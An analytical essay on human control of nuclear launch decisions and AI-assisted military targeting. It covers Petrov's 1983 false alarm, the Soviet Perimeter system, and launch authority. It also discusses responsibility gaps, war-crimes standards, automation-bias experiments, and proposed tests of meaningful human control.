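Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. The system reported an American missile launch, then four more, and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest that high clouds above a Montana missile base reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. They call this a guess, but the positions of the sun, the satellite and the base fit it well.

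Petrov told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that protocol required him to base his decision on the computer's readouts, but he doubted them. Radar operators had seen no missiles, and he found it suspicious that the signal had passed 28 or 29 checks so cleanly. He also believed nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

That last thought takes account of a probability that the computer's rating left out. The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the probability that an attack would produce that display, divided by the probability that a fault would. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack was a hundred times less likely than a fault that night, that one attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles, and that half of all faults would look like this. The odds of a real attack would then be 1/100 times 1/50, or 1 to 5,000. Petrov was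 much less sure and later put his chances of being right at 50-50, but he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction.

Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), also by Podvig, reports that the computer sent the alarm up the chain automatically. At least three command centres stood above Petrov's, ending with the General Staff. Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop the signal, but he could tell the next officer that it was false. This differs from the popular version, in which he prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alarm from his superiors. Podvig adds that the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on its territory. On a warning alone, leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command that prepared the forces.

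The BBC article instead treats retaliation as almost certain. Podvig is more convincing because he explains the steps between the satellite and a launch, though he concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Petrov didn't know either, and his judgement deserves credit whichever account is right.

He received a reprimand, officially for mistakes in the logbook. According to Forden and colleagues, he believed investigators wanted a scapegoat for hardware the authorities had rushed into service. The people who built the system were also blamed, at least privately. A semi-official Russian history cited by Podvig records a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the chief designer.

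### Perimeter: permission given in advance

Soviet leaders also feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order a response, so they built Perimeter. It entered service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which relays a *Wired* interview with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces.

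David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the system, describes a sequence with four conditions in a passage quoted by Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*:

- leaders who feared an attack had given a "permission sanction" in advance;
- seismic sensors had picked up nuclear explosions on Soviet soil;
- all communications with the leadership had failed;
- duty officers in a deep bunker then launched command rockets, which flew across the country and broadcast the launch order to the missiles.

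On this account, the machine checked the second and third conditions, and people supplied the first and last. An earthquake that cut the telephone lines would not have met all the conditions.

Some descriptions make the system sound fully automatic. The *Wired* article, reposted as Infowarrior's *Soviet Doomsday Machine*, reports Yarynich as saying that the system's purpose was to guarantee an automatic response. But it also reports that once the conditions were met, the system passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. RAND, an American research institute, calls it an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. RAND's description conflicts with Hoffman's account less than it seems to, since a bunker crew would also launch without real-time orders from the leadership.

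The evidence about the Soviet system is much weaker than the evidence about the American alarms. No published Soviet order sets out the conditions, and most accounts trace back to a few former insiders. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collected interviews with such people for the Pentagon, and part of the disagreement starts with those interviews. The insiders are valuable witnesses, but they may remember a design that never entered service. The version with a crew seems more likely, mainly because it is more detailed.

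The crew could refuse to launch, but they would have had almost no way to learn of a reason to refuse. They would have been underground and out of contact, with little except the sensors to tell them what had happened, and their superiors would already have given permission. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that Perimeter put launch orders in the hands of so few people with so much automation. But the system may also have made a hasty launch less tempting, because a leader who doubted a warning could switch Perimeter on and wait.

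Viktor Yesin, a retired missile forces general, has said that Russia modernised Perimeter, according to an Interfax report translated in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. It is not publicly known whether a crew still has to act.

### The president's order and the people who carry it out

The American president would normally consult advisers before ordering a nuclear strike, but he needs nobody's consent, and neither the defence secretary nor Congress has a veto. He identifies himself to the Pentagon's command centre with codes from a card. Officers there turn his choice into a coded order and transmit it. Crews in missile bunkers and submarines check that the message is authentic, and at least two people must act together to launch.

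All these people must verify that the order is genuine, which is different from judging whether it is wise. Military law also requires them to refuse a plainly unlawful order, and former commanders of the nuclear forces have said they would refuse one. This duty may be a real check for a general on the telephone with the president, but it is hardly one for a crew who see only a coded message. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

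In the defence act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress stated as policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision. This protects the steps after the president has decided. The Pentagon had made a broader promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to *informing* the decision as well as executing it, but a new administration can replace such a review. Neither text created an offence or named an officer who would answer for a breach. The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 concerns conventional strikes.

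### What other nuclear states have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not define control or provide a way to verify it, so a leader who had four minutes to approve a computer program's recommendation could still claim to comply.

Britain and France had joined the United States in a similar promise in 2022, which also covered actions that inform the decision. Russia joined neither statement. Its November 2024 nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to the president and lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for nuclear use, so the rule itself depends partly on how reliable the warning is. In India and Pakistan, bodies chaired by the prime minister hold the authority. Israel does not acknowledge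 having nuclear weapons and has declared no rule for using them.

North Korea has come closest to endorsing automation. Its 2022 law gives the leader sole command but provides for an "automatic" and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not make clear whether a machine would launch the missiles or officers would follow a prearranged plan.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it. Their votes suggest that they are reluctant to let other countries define human control, but are not evidence that either wants software to decide.

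### The minutes and the screen

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to cross between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine can take much less. A president who wants to launch before the missiles land has to decide within that flight time, minus the time needed to detect and assess the attack, reach and brief him, and transmit the order and launch. Suppose assessment takes six minutes, as it did in 1979, and the other steps take invented values of two minutes for detection, five for reaching and briefing him, and seven for transmitting the order and launching. These steps total 20 minutes, which leaves him ten minutes to decide if the missile is land-based and none if it comes from a submarine and arrives in 15.

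A serious argument for using software is that if it assessed an attack in one minute instead of six, the president would have five more minutes to decide. But officers in 1979 used those six minutes to compare the warning with the sensors, which stopped the alarm, and faster software might save time by cutting that check. A president can also choose to wait until weapons have exploded, which removes the deadline but risks losing some of his forces. The Arms Control Association notes that the American and Russian leaders both keep the option of retaliating before any weapons explode.

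The head of state's decision also depends on what the officers below can see. In 1980 they caught the error partly because the numbers were absurd. The 1979 scenario was more convincing, and officers used direct lines to the sensors to establish that it was false. Podvig asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI program instead of a number. Calling NORAD might not help if nobody there knew how the program had reached its assessment. A coherent but false assessment would resemble the 1979 alarm more than the 1980 one, and officers would again need a source that the program had not processed.

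The president's authority also does not cover the protective steps that others take on a warning, such as starting bomber engines or launching command aircraft. The other side may notice these steps. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked an American defence official whether Soviet officers could react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. He did not assure them that this wouldn't happen, and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as America's, according to the National Security Archive.

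A false alarm has reached a head of state at least once. In January 1995, a research rocket launched off Norway looked on Russian radars like the start of an American attack. President Boris Yeltsin said that it prompted him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, according to the Arms Control Association, but he did not order a launch.

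## Whether the responsible officer still controls the decision

A president who ordered a launch on a false warning would be using an authority that belongs to him alone, but relying on an assessment he had no time to check. Officers far below him are in a similar position when they approve a target that software found and described. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about whether it is fair to blame such an officer for a mistake, and whether anyone else is to blame if it isn't.

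### The responsibility gap

Applied to targeting software, the argument that nobody is to blame has five steps:

1. A person is fairly to blame for a wrongful death only if they knew, or could have found out, what they were doing and could have acted differently.
2. Software that finds, identifies and ranks targets leaves the approving officer with less knowledge and less control.
3. In some attacks, it leaves too little of either for blame to be fair.
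4. Nobody else had the knowledge and control that the officer lacked.
5. In those attacks, nobody is fairly to blame.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. He argued that neither the maker nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do after it learns from new data, so neither controls it in the way blame requires. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes a broader worry that teams of people and AI spread agency in ways that obscure who is responsible.

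Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons that choose their own targets in "Killer Robots" (2007). He argued that blame could not fairly fall on the programmers, who may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, or on the commander, who cannot predict or control its particular choices, and that punishing the machine would mean nothing. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths. According to the Irish Examiner's *International treaty to curb military use of AI 'urgent and essential'*, Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard law lecturer, planned to tell an Irish parliamentary committee in 2026 that it is difficult to hold operators or companies accountable "for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand".

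The argument from unpredictability is weaker when the officer knows the error rate. An artillery officer cannot predict which shell will stray, but she knows how widely shells scatter and is to blame if she fires too close to a hospital. Similarly, if tests show that a classifier is wrong one time in ten, an officer who has seen the results knows the risk she is taking, though not which targets it will get wrong. The argument is stronger when nobody knows the error rate, for example in new terrain, although even then somebody decided to use a program that nobody had tested there.

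The fourth step therefore looks weakest. Somebody usually set the threshold, bought the software or decided how often staff would update the database. Blame is often divided among many people, none of whom has a large enough share for a court or disciplinary board to act on. This is a serious problem, but a better record of who made each choice could reduce it, whereas no record could fill the kind of gap Matthias described.

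The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) that when something goes wrong in an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who built it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), by the Indian researcher Khyati Singh in Small Wars Journal, argues that placing the whole burden of a targeting decision on the final operator ignores how little time or information that person may have to contest a recommendation.

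The military record gives Elish some support. Authorities considered or imposed punishment for people working at or near the screens after the *Vincennes* shootdown, the second Patriot shootdown of 2003 and the Soviet false alarm of 1983. More often, though, they have punished nobody, which is closer to what Matthias and Sparrow feared. But secrecy and armed forces' reluctance to punish their own members explain much of this, and neither depends on how the software works.

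### What commanders already answer for

Soldiers can reply that commanders have always been responsible for acts they did not see. A ship's captain, for example, answers for a grounding that happened while she was asleep. This is a good reply if "answering" means explaining what happened and perhaps losing the command. It is a much weaker argument for sending her to prison, which normally requires that she was herself at fault.

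Another reply to Sparrow is that the commander is at fault for an earlier choice. A driver who sets out with brakes she knows are faulty cannot excuse a crash by saying she couldn't stop. Likewise, a colonel who relies on a classifier she knows confuses pipes with rocket tubes, and orders no extra check, is to blame for that decision even if she had only seconds to judge the truck. This seems the best answer because it does not require her to have controlled the program's individual outputs.

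Officers are at fault for relying on flawed software only if they had a choice. Many use software that a higher headquarters bought and told them to use. If they lacked the authority to change its settings or stop using it, the fault lies with whoever fielded it, provided that person knew or should have known its weaknesses. American rules require senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons but generally not software that proposes targets, so it may be hard to say whose duty it was to find those weaknesses.

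A third reply is that the state is responsible whether or not any individual is at fault. This may matter most to families seeking compensation, but an official who set a careless threshold faces little pressure when the treasury pays. The United States, for example, paid the families of those killed on Flight 655 without disciplining anyone.

### Where criminal law leaves a gap

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless the Statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Judges at the International Criminal Court have disagreed about whether consciously accepting a risk is enough. In 2007, a pre-trial chamber held that it was enough in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader. Another rejected that view in the Bemba case in 2009. In 2014, the Appeals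 Chamber described the standard for foreseeing a consequence as virtual certainty.

Lawyers who want to include recklessness rely on the phrase "unless otherwise provided" and on customary law, including the Yugoslav tribunal's acceptance of recklessness. In its commentary on Additional Protocol I, the ICRC also interprets "wilfully" as covering recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The table shows how these positions apply to an officer who approves an attack on a school with no military use.

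| What the officer knew | War crime on the strict reading? | War crime if recklessness is enough? | Violation by the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew, or was virtually certain, that it was a school | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knew of a serious risk that it was a school, and went ahead | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Did not realise, but a feasible check would have revealed it | No | No | Yes |
| Did not realise, after every feasible check | No | No | Probably not |

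The gap covers an officer who did not make a feasible check and, on the strict reading, one who took a serious risk. It existed before computers, since a planner with an old paper map could make the same mistake. But software can bring more attacks into the gap, because an officer who reads a confidently worded description on a screen has less reason to suspect a mistake. An attack that would once have been reckless may then be only negligent, though it is no less dangerous to the people in the building.

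National law can fill part of the gap. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty, and Ukraine has an offence of negligence in military service. But an armed force usually has to prosecute one of its own officers, and the penalty may be small compared with the harm.

Proving what an officer knew is also difficult when the people with the relevant knowledge worked in another office. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that relying on information known to be outdated may amount to reckless disregard for civilians. They cite a former American intelligence analyst who said in a Sky documentary that staff had repeatedly warned their superiors about old target records. Internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but in his account many records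 had gone years without a review.

If he is right, the UN mission's finding on Minab raises the same difficulty, because "they knew" may be true of the institution but not of the officer who approved a particular strike. A criminal court might convict a superior who knew the records were dangerously old and still put them into use, but on the strict reading a prosecutor would have to show more than awareness of a risk.

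Woodcock and Dorsey also warn that fast targeting may change what courts consider reasonable. If every headquarters approves targets in a minute, a commander who does the same will look like a reasonable commander. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an attacker cannot use time pressure it created to excuse failing to take feasible precautions. This argument is convincing for an attack planned in peacetime. It applies less clearly to a battery under fire, where the enemy sets much of the pace, although someone still chose how to equip and train its crew.

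### Experiments with human and machine advice

Researchers can partly test how much software weakens an officer's judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

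Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten timed rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they gave a first answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. They randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

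The clearest result is that cadets were less likely than the public to follow the AI when it was wrong in easier rounds. Cadets followed the wrong advice in an estimated 8.3 per cent of these rounds (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). The estimates are based on 870 rounds and adjust for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and other differences. Cadets also took more account of how well the AI had been tested, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with one still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

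This is encouraging for armies, but it does not show that military training made the difference. Cadets averaged 77 per cent in the practice rounds. The public averaged 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers, and so had good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but the cadets may also have tried harder or been more used to such tasks. The result depends on only 20 cadet errors, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey.

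The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. The figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Given the design, there should have been about 260 such rounds for the cadets (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, AI advice in four of nine conditions, and a contradiction in half of those). They report 516, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. Many of the supposed rejections may therefore be rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already right and the cadet had no reason to change it.

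The evidence for algorithm aversion is better outside the military. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when it forecast better than a human. In a headquarters, the same reaction could lead staff to dismiss a program's warning that a target may be a school, and people inside could be killed.

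The West Point experiment has limited relevance to a targeting cell, mainly because participants answered before they saw the advice and so had a judgement of their own to defend. An officer who opens a list of proposed targets usually sees the program's answer first and may never form an independent one. In the easier rounds, participants could also check the advice against the picture, while an officer may have only a label and a score.

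The experiment's AI was wrong about half the time, while armies would presumably use a much more accurate one. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 correct proposals may therefore be less alert to an error in the next one than a cadet who has seen several mistakes in ten minutes.

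The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Officials' accounts of the lead-up to the Minab strike describe this kind of mistake, with some Central Command staff expecting the software to flag old intelligence. The survey tested individuals, who may follow the software because a superior has ordered it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the fault would then lie with the organisation's procedures rather than the operator's bias.

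### Tests of real control

"The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of the US House of Representatives on 16 September 2026, according to Military Times. She was one of five witnesses at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. She said the person making the final decision often lacks the time, the information or the ability to challenge a recommendation. Proposals for a better test mostly cover those three things and whether records allow someone to check the decision later.

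An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. The target arrives at 02:47 from an ally's AI model, with a confidence score of 0.94. The legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The ally's intelligence staff spent 16 hours studying the target, but the commander has never met them. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet set the standard for this decision.

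The article proposes several procedures a unit could adopt in the meantime. The operator would read out the model, its confidence score and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each. A second officer would have to approve strikes above a chosen level of risk. The legal officer would ask five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. The scenario allows 30 seconds, which leaves six seconds for each question and its answer. The questions are sensible, but staff would have to collect most of the answers before the 30 seconds began.

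A minimum time for each decision would be easy to enforce and would expose the worst practices, but it cannot be the only test. An officer may need only ten seconds to recognise a missile launcher in a clear video, and may learn nothing from an hour with an outdated record.

That makes access to evidence at least as important as time. Small Wars Journal proposes a "comprehension test", under which an operator must be able to explain why the system recommended a target and where the system is weak. It might, for example, be unable to tell a fighter with a weapon from a civilian with a shovel. This knowledge would help an officer decide when to be suspicious, but she could understand the system perfectly and still not know what is inside the building. She also needs the recent image or the intercepted message, preferably from a source the system did not use.

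The commission opened its hearing with a story about this kind of evidence. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The story is a good argument for human judgement, but Ellison was close enough to see the man's face. An officer looking at a dot on a map would not have had that clue, even if a person had put the dot there.

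Nearly every officer in these systems has the formal power to refuse a target, but it is harder to find out whether they use it well. The rejection rate alone is not enough to tell. Suppose 100 proposals include ten mistakes, and two officers each refuse ten proposals. One refuses at random and on average catches one mistake, leaving nine among the 90 approved, so the share of wrong targets is still 10 percent. The other, with the same rejection rate, catches eight mistakes and leaves two.

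An army could measure the difference by inserting false targets into exercises and counting how many its officers catch, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. This would fit Mysyshyn's advice to test systems under realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt them. It would also show how well the officer and the software perform together, which matters more than the accuracy of either alone. However, officers who know they are in an exercise may be more careful than usual.

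Records can show later whether an officer controlled a decision, although they do not give her control at the time. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that complex AI systems can be hard to audit and that small changes in their inputs can produce very different outputs. These problems make it hard to explain why a program proposed a target, but they interfere much less with establishing what the officer saw. A unit can save the screen, the score, the model's version, the age of the underlying record and the time of approval without understanding the model.

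The Pentagon's wider system for learning from such records has weakened. Military Times reports that an inspector general's review in May 2026 found that the department had lost or reassigned civilian-harm staff, stopped funding a data platform and let a senior steering committee stop meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties disclose whether AI was involved. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of thousands of strikes. His question seems more important, because readers would learn little from Klasing's proposed disclosure if nobody had checked whether the targets were correct.

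### "Command" instead of "control"

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "meaningful human control", a phrase common in debates about autonomous weapons, is the wrong standard because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. They prefer "meaningful human command", drawing on Australian doctrine, which says that a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and that the commander's job is to make decisions and lead. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders.

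Their model is mission command, under which a commander explains an operation's purpose, sets the acceptable risk and lets subordinates decide how to achieve the result. This describes modern operations better than the image of an officer approving every movement. It also draws attention to decisions made well before an attack, such as the area a drone may search or the error rate a commander will accept.

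The comparison with human subordinates has limits, though. A lieutenant can ask what an order means, notice that the situation has changed and refuse to commit a crime. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they judge that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. Command responsibility in law also depends on a guilty subordinate, and a program cannot be one.

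The word "command" would therefore make responsibility clearer if commanders had to sign off on a system's limits, acceptable error rate and checks before using it. But it would weaken responsibility if an army used the word to excuse officers from examining individual attacks but did not require commanders to sign off beforehand.

### Whether faster analysis gives officers more time

Supporters of targeting software argue that it can improve human judgement by taking over exhausting work. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, testified to Congress that before Project Maven, analysts typically spent 16-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his forces often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. Feldstein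 told the commission that software could also verify intelligence and detect changes in images, which is the kind of check that might have revealed a school.

When software speeds up analysis, staff get more time to judge each target only if the number of targets doesn't grow too much. If they have *H* working hours for *N* targets and analysis takes *a* hours per target, they have *H*/*N* − *a* hours to judge each one. In an invented example, staff have 100 hours for 100 targets and analysis takes half an hour per target, which leaves half an hour to judge each one. If software cuts the analysis to six minutes, they gain 24 minutes per target. But if the list also grows to 500 targets, they have only six minutes to judge each one. They have more time per judgement than before only if the list stays below about 167 targets.

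Faster analysis does not lengthen the commander's working day. It helps her if it brings her the evidence earlier or in a clearer form, and if her superiors do not respond by asking for a longer list.

They have at least sometimes wanted more targets. In a sworn declaration quoted by Task & Purpose, Stanley said AI had helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. Like the count of strikes on the war's first day, this figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target. But Stanley measured the software's benefit by the number of targets attacked, and the Pentagon has published no comparable figure for any extra time officers gained to examine them.
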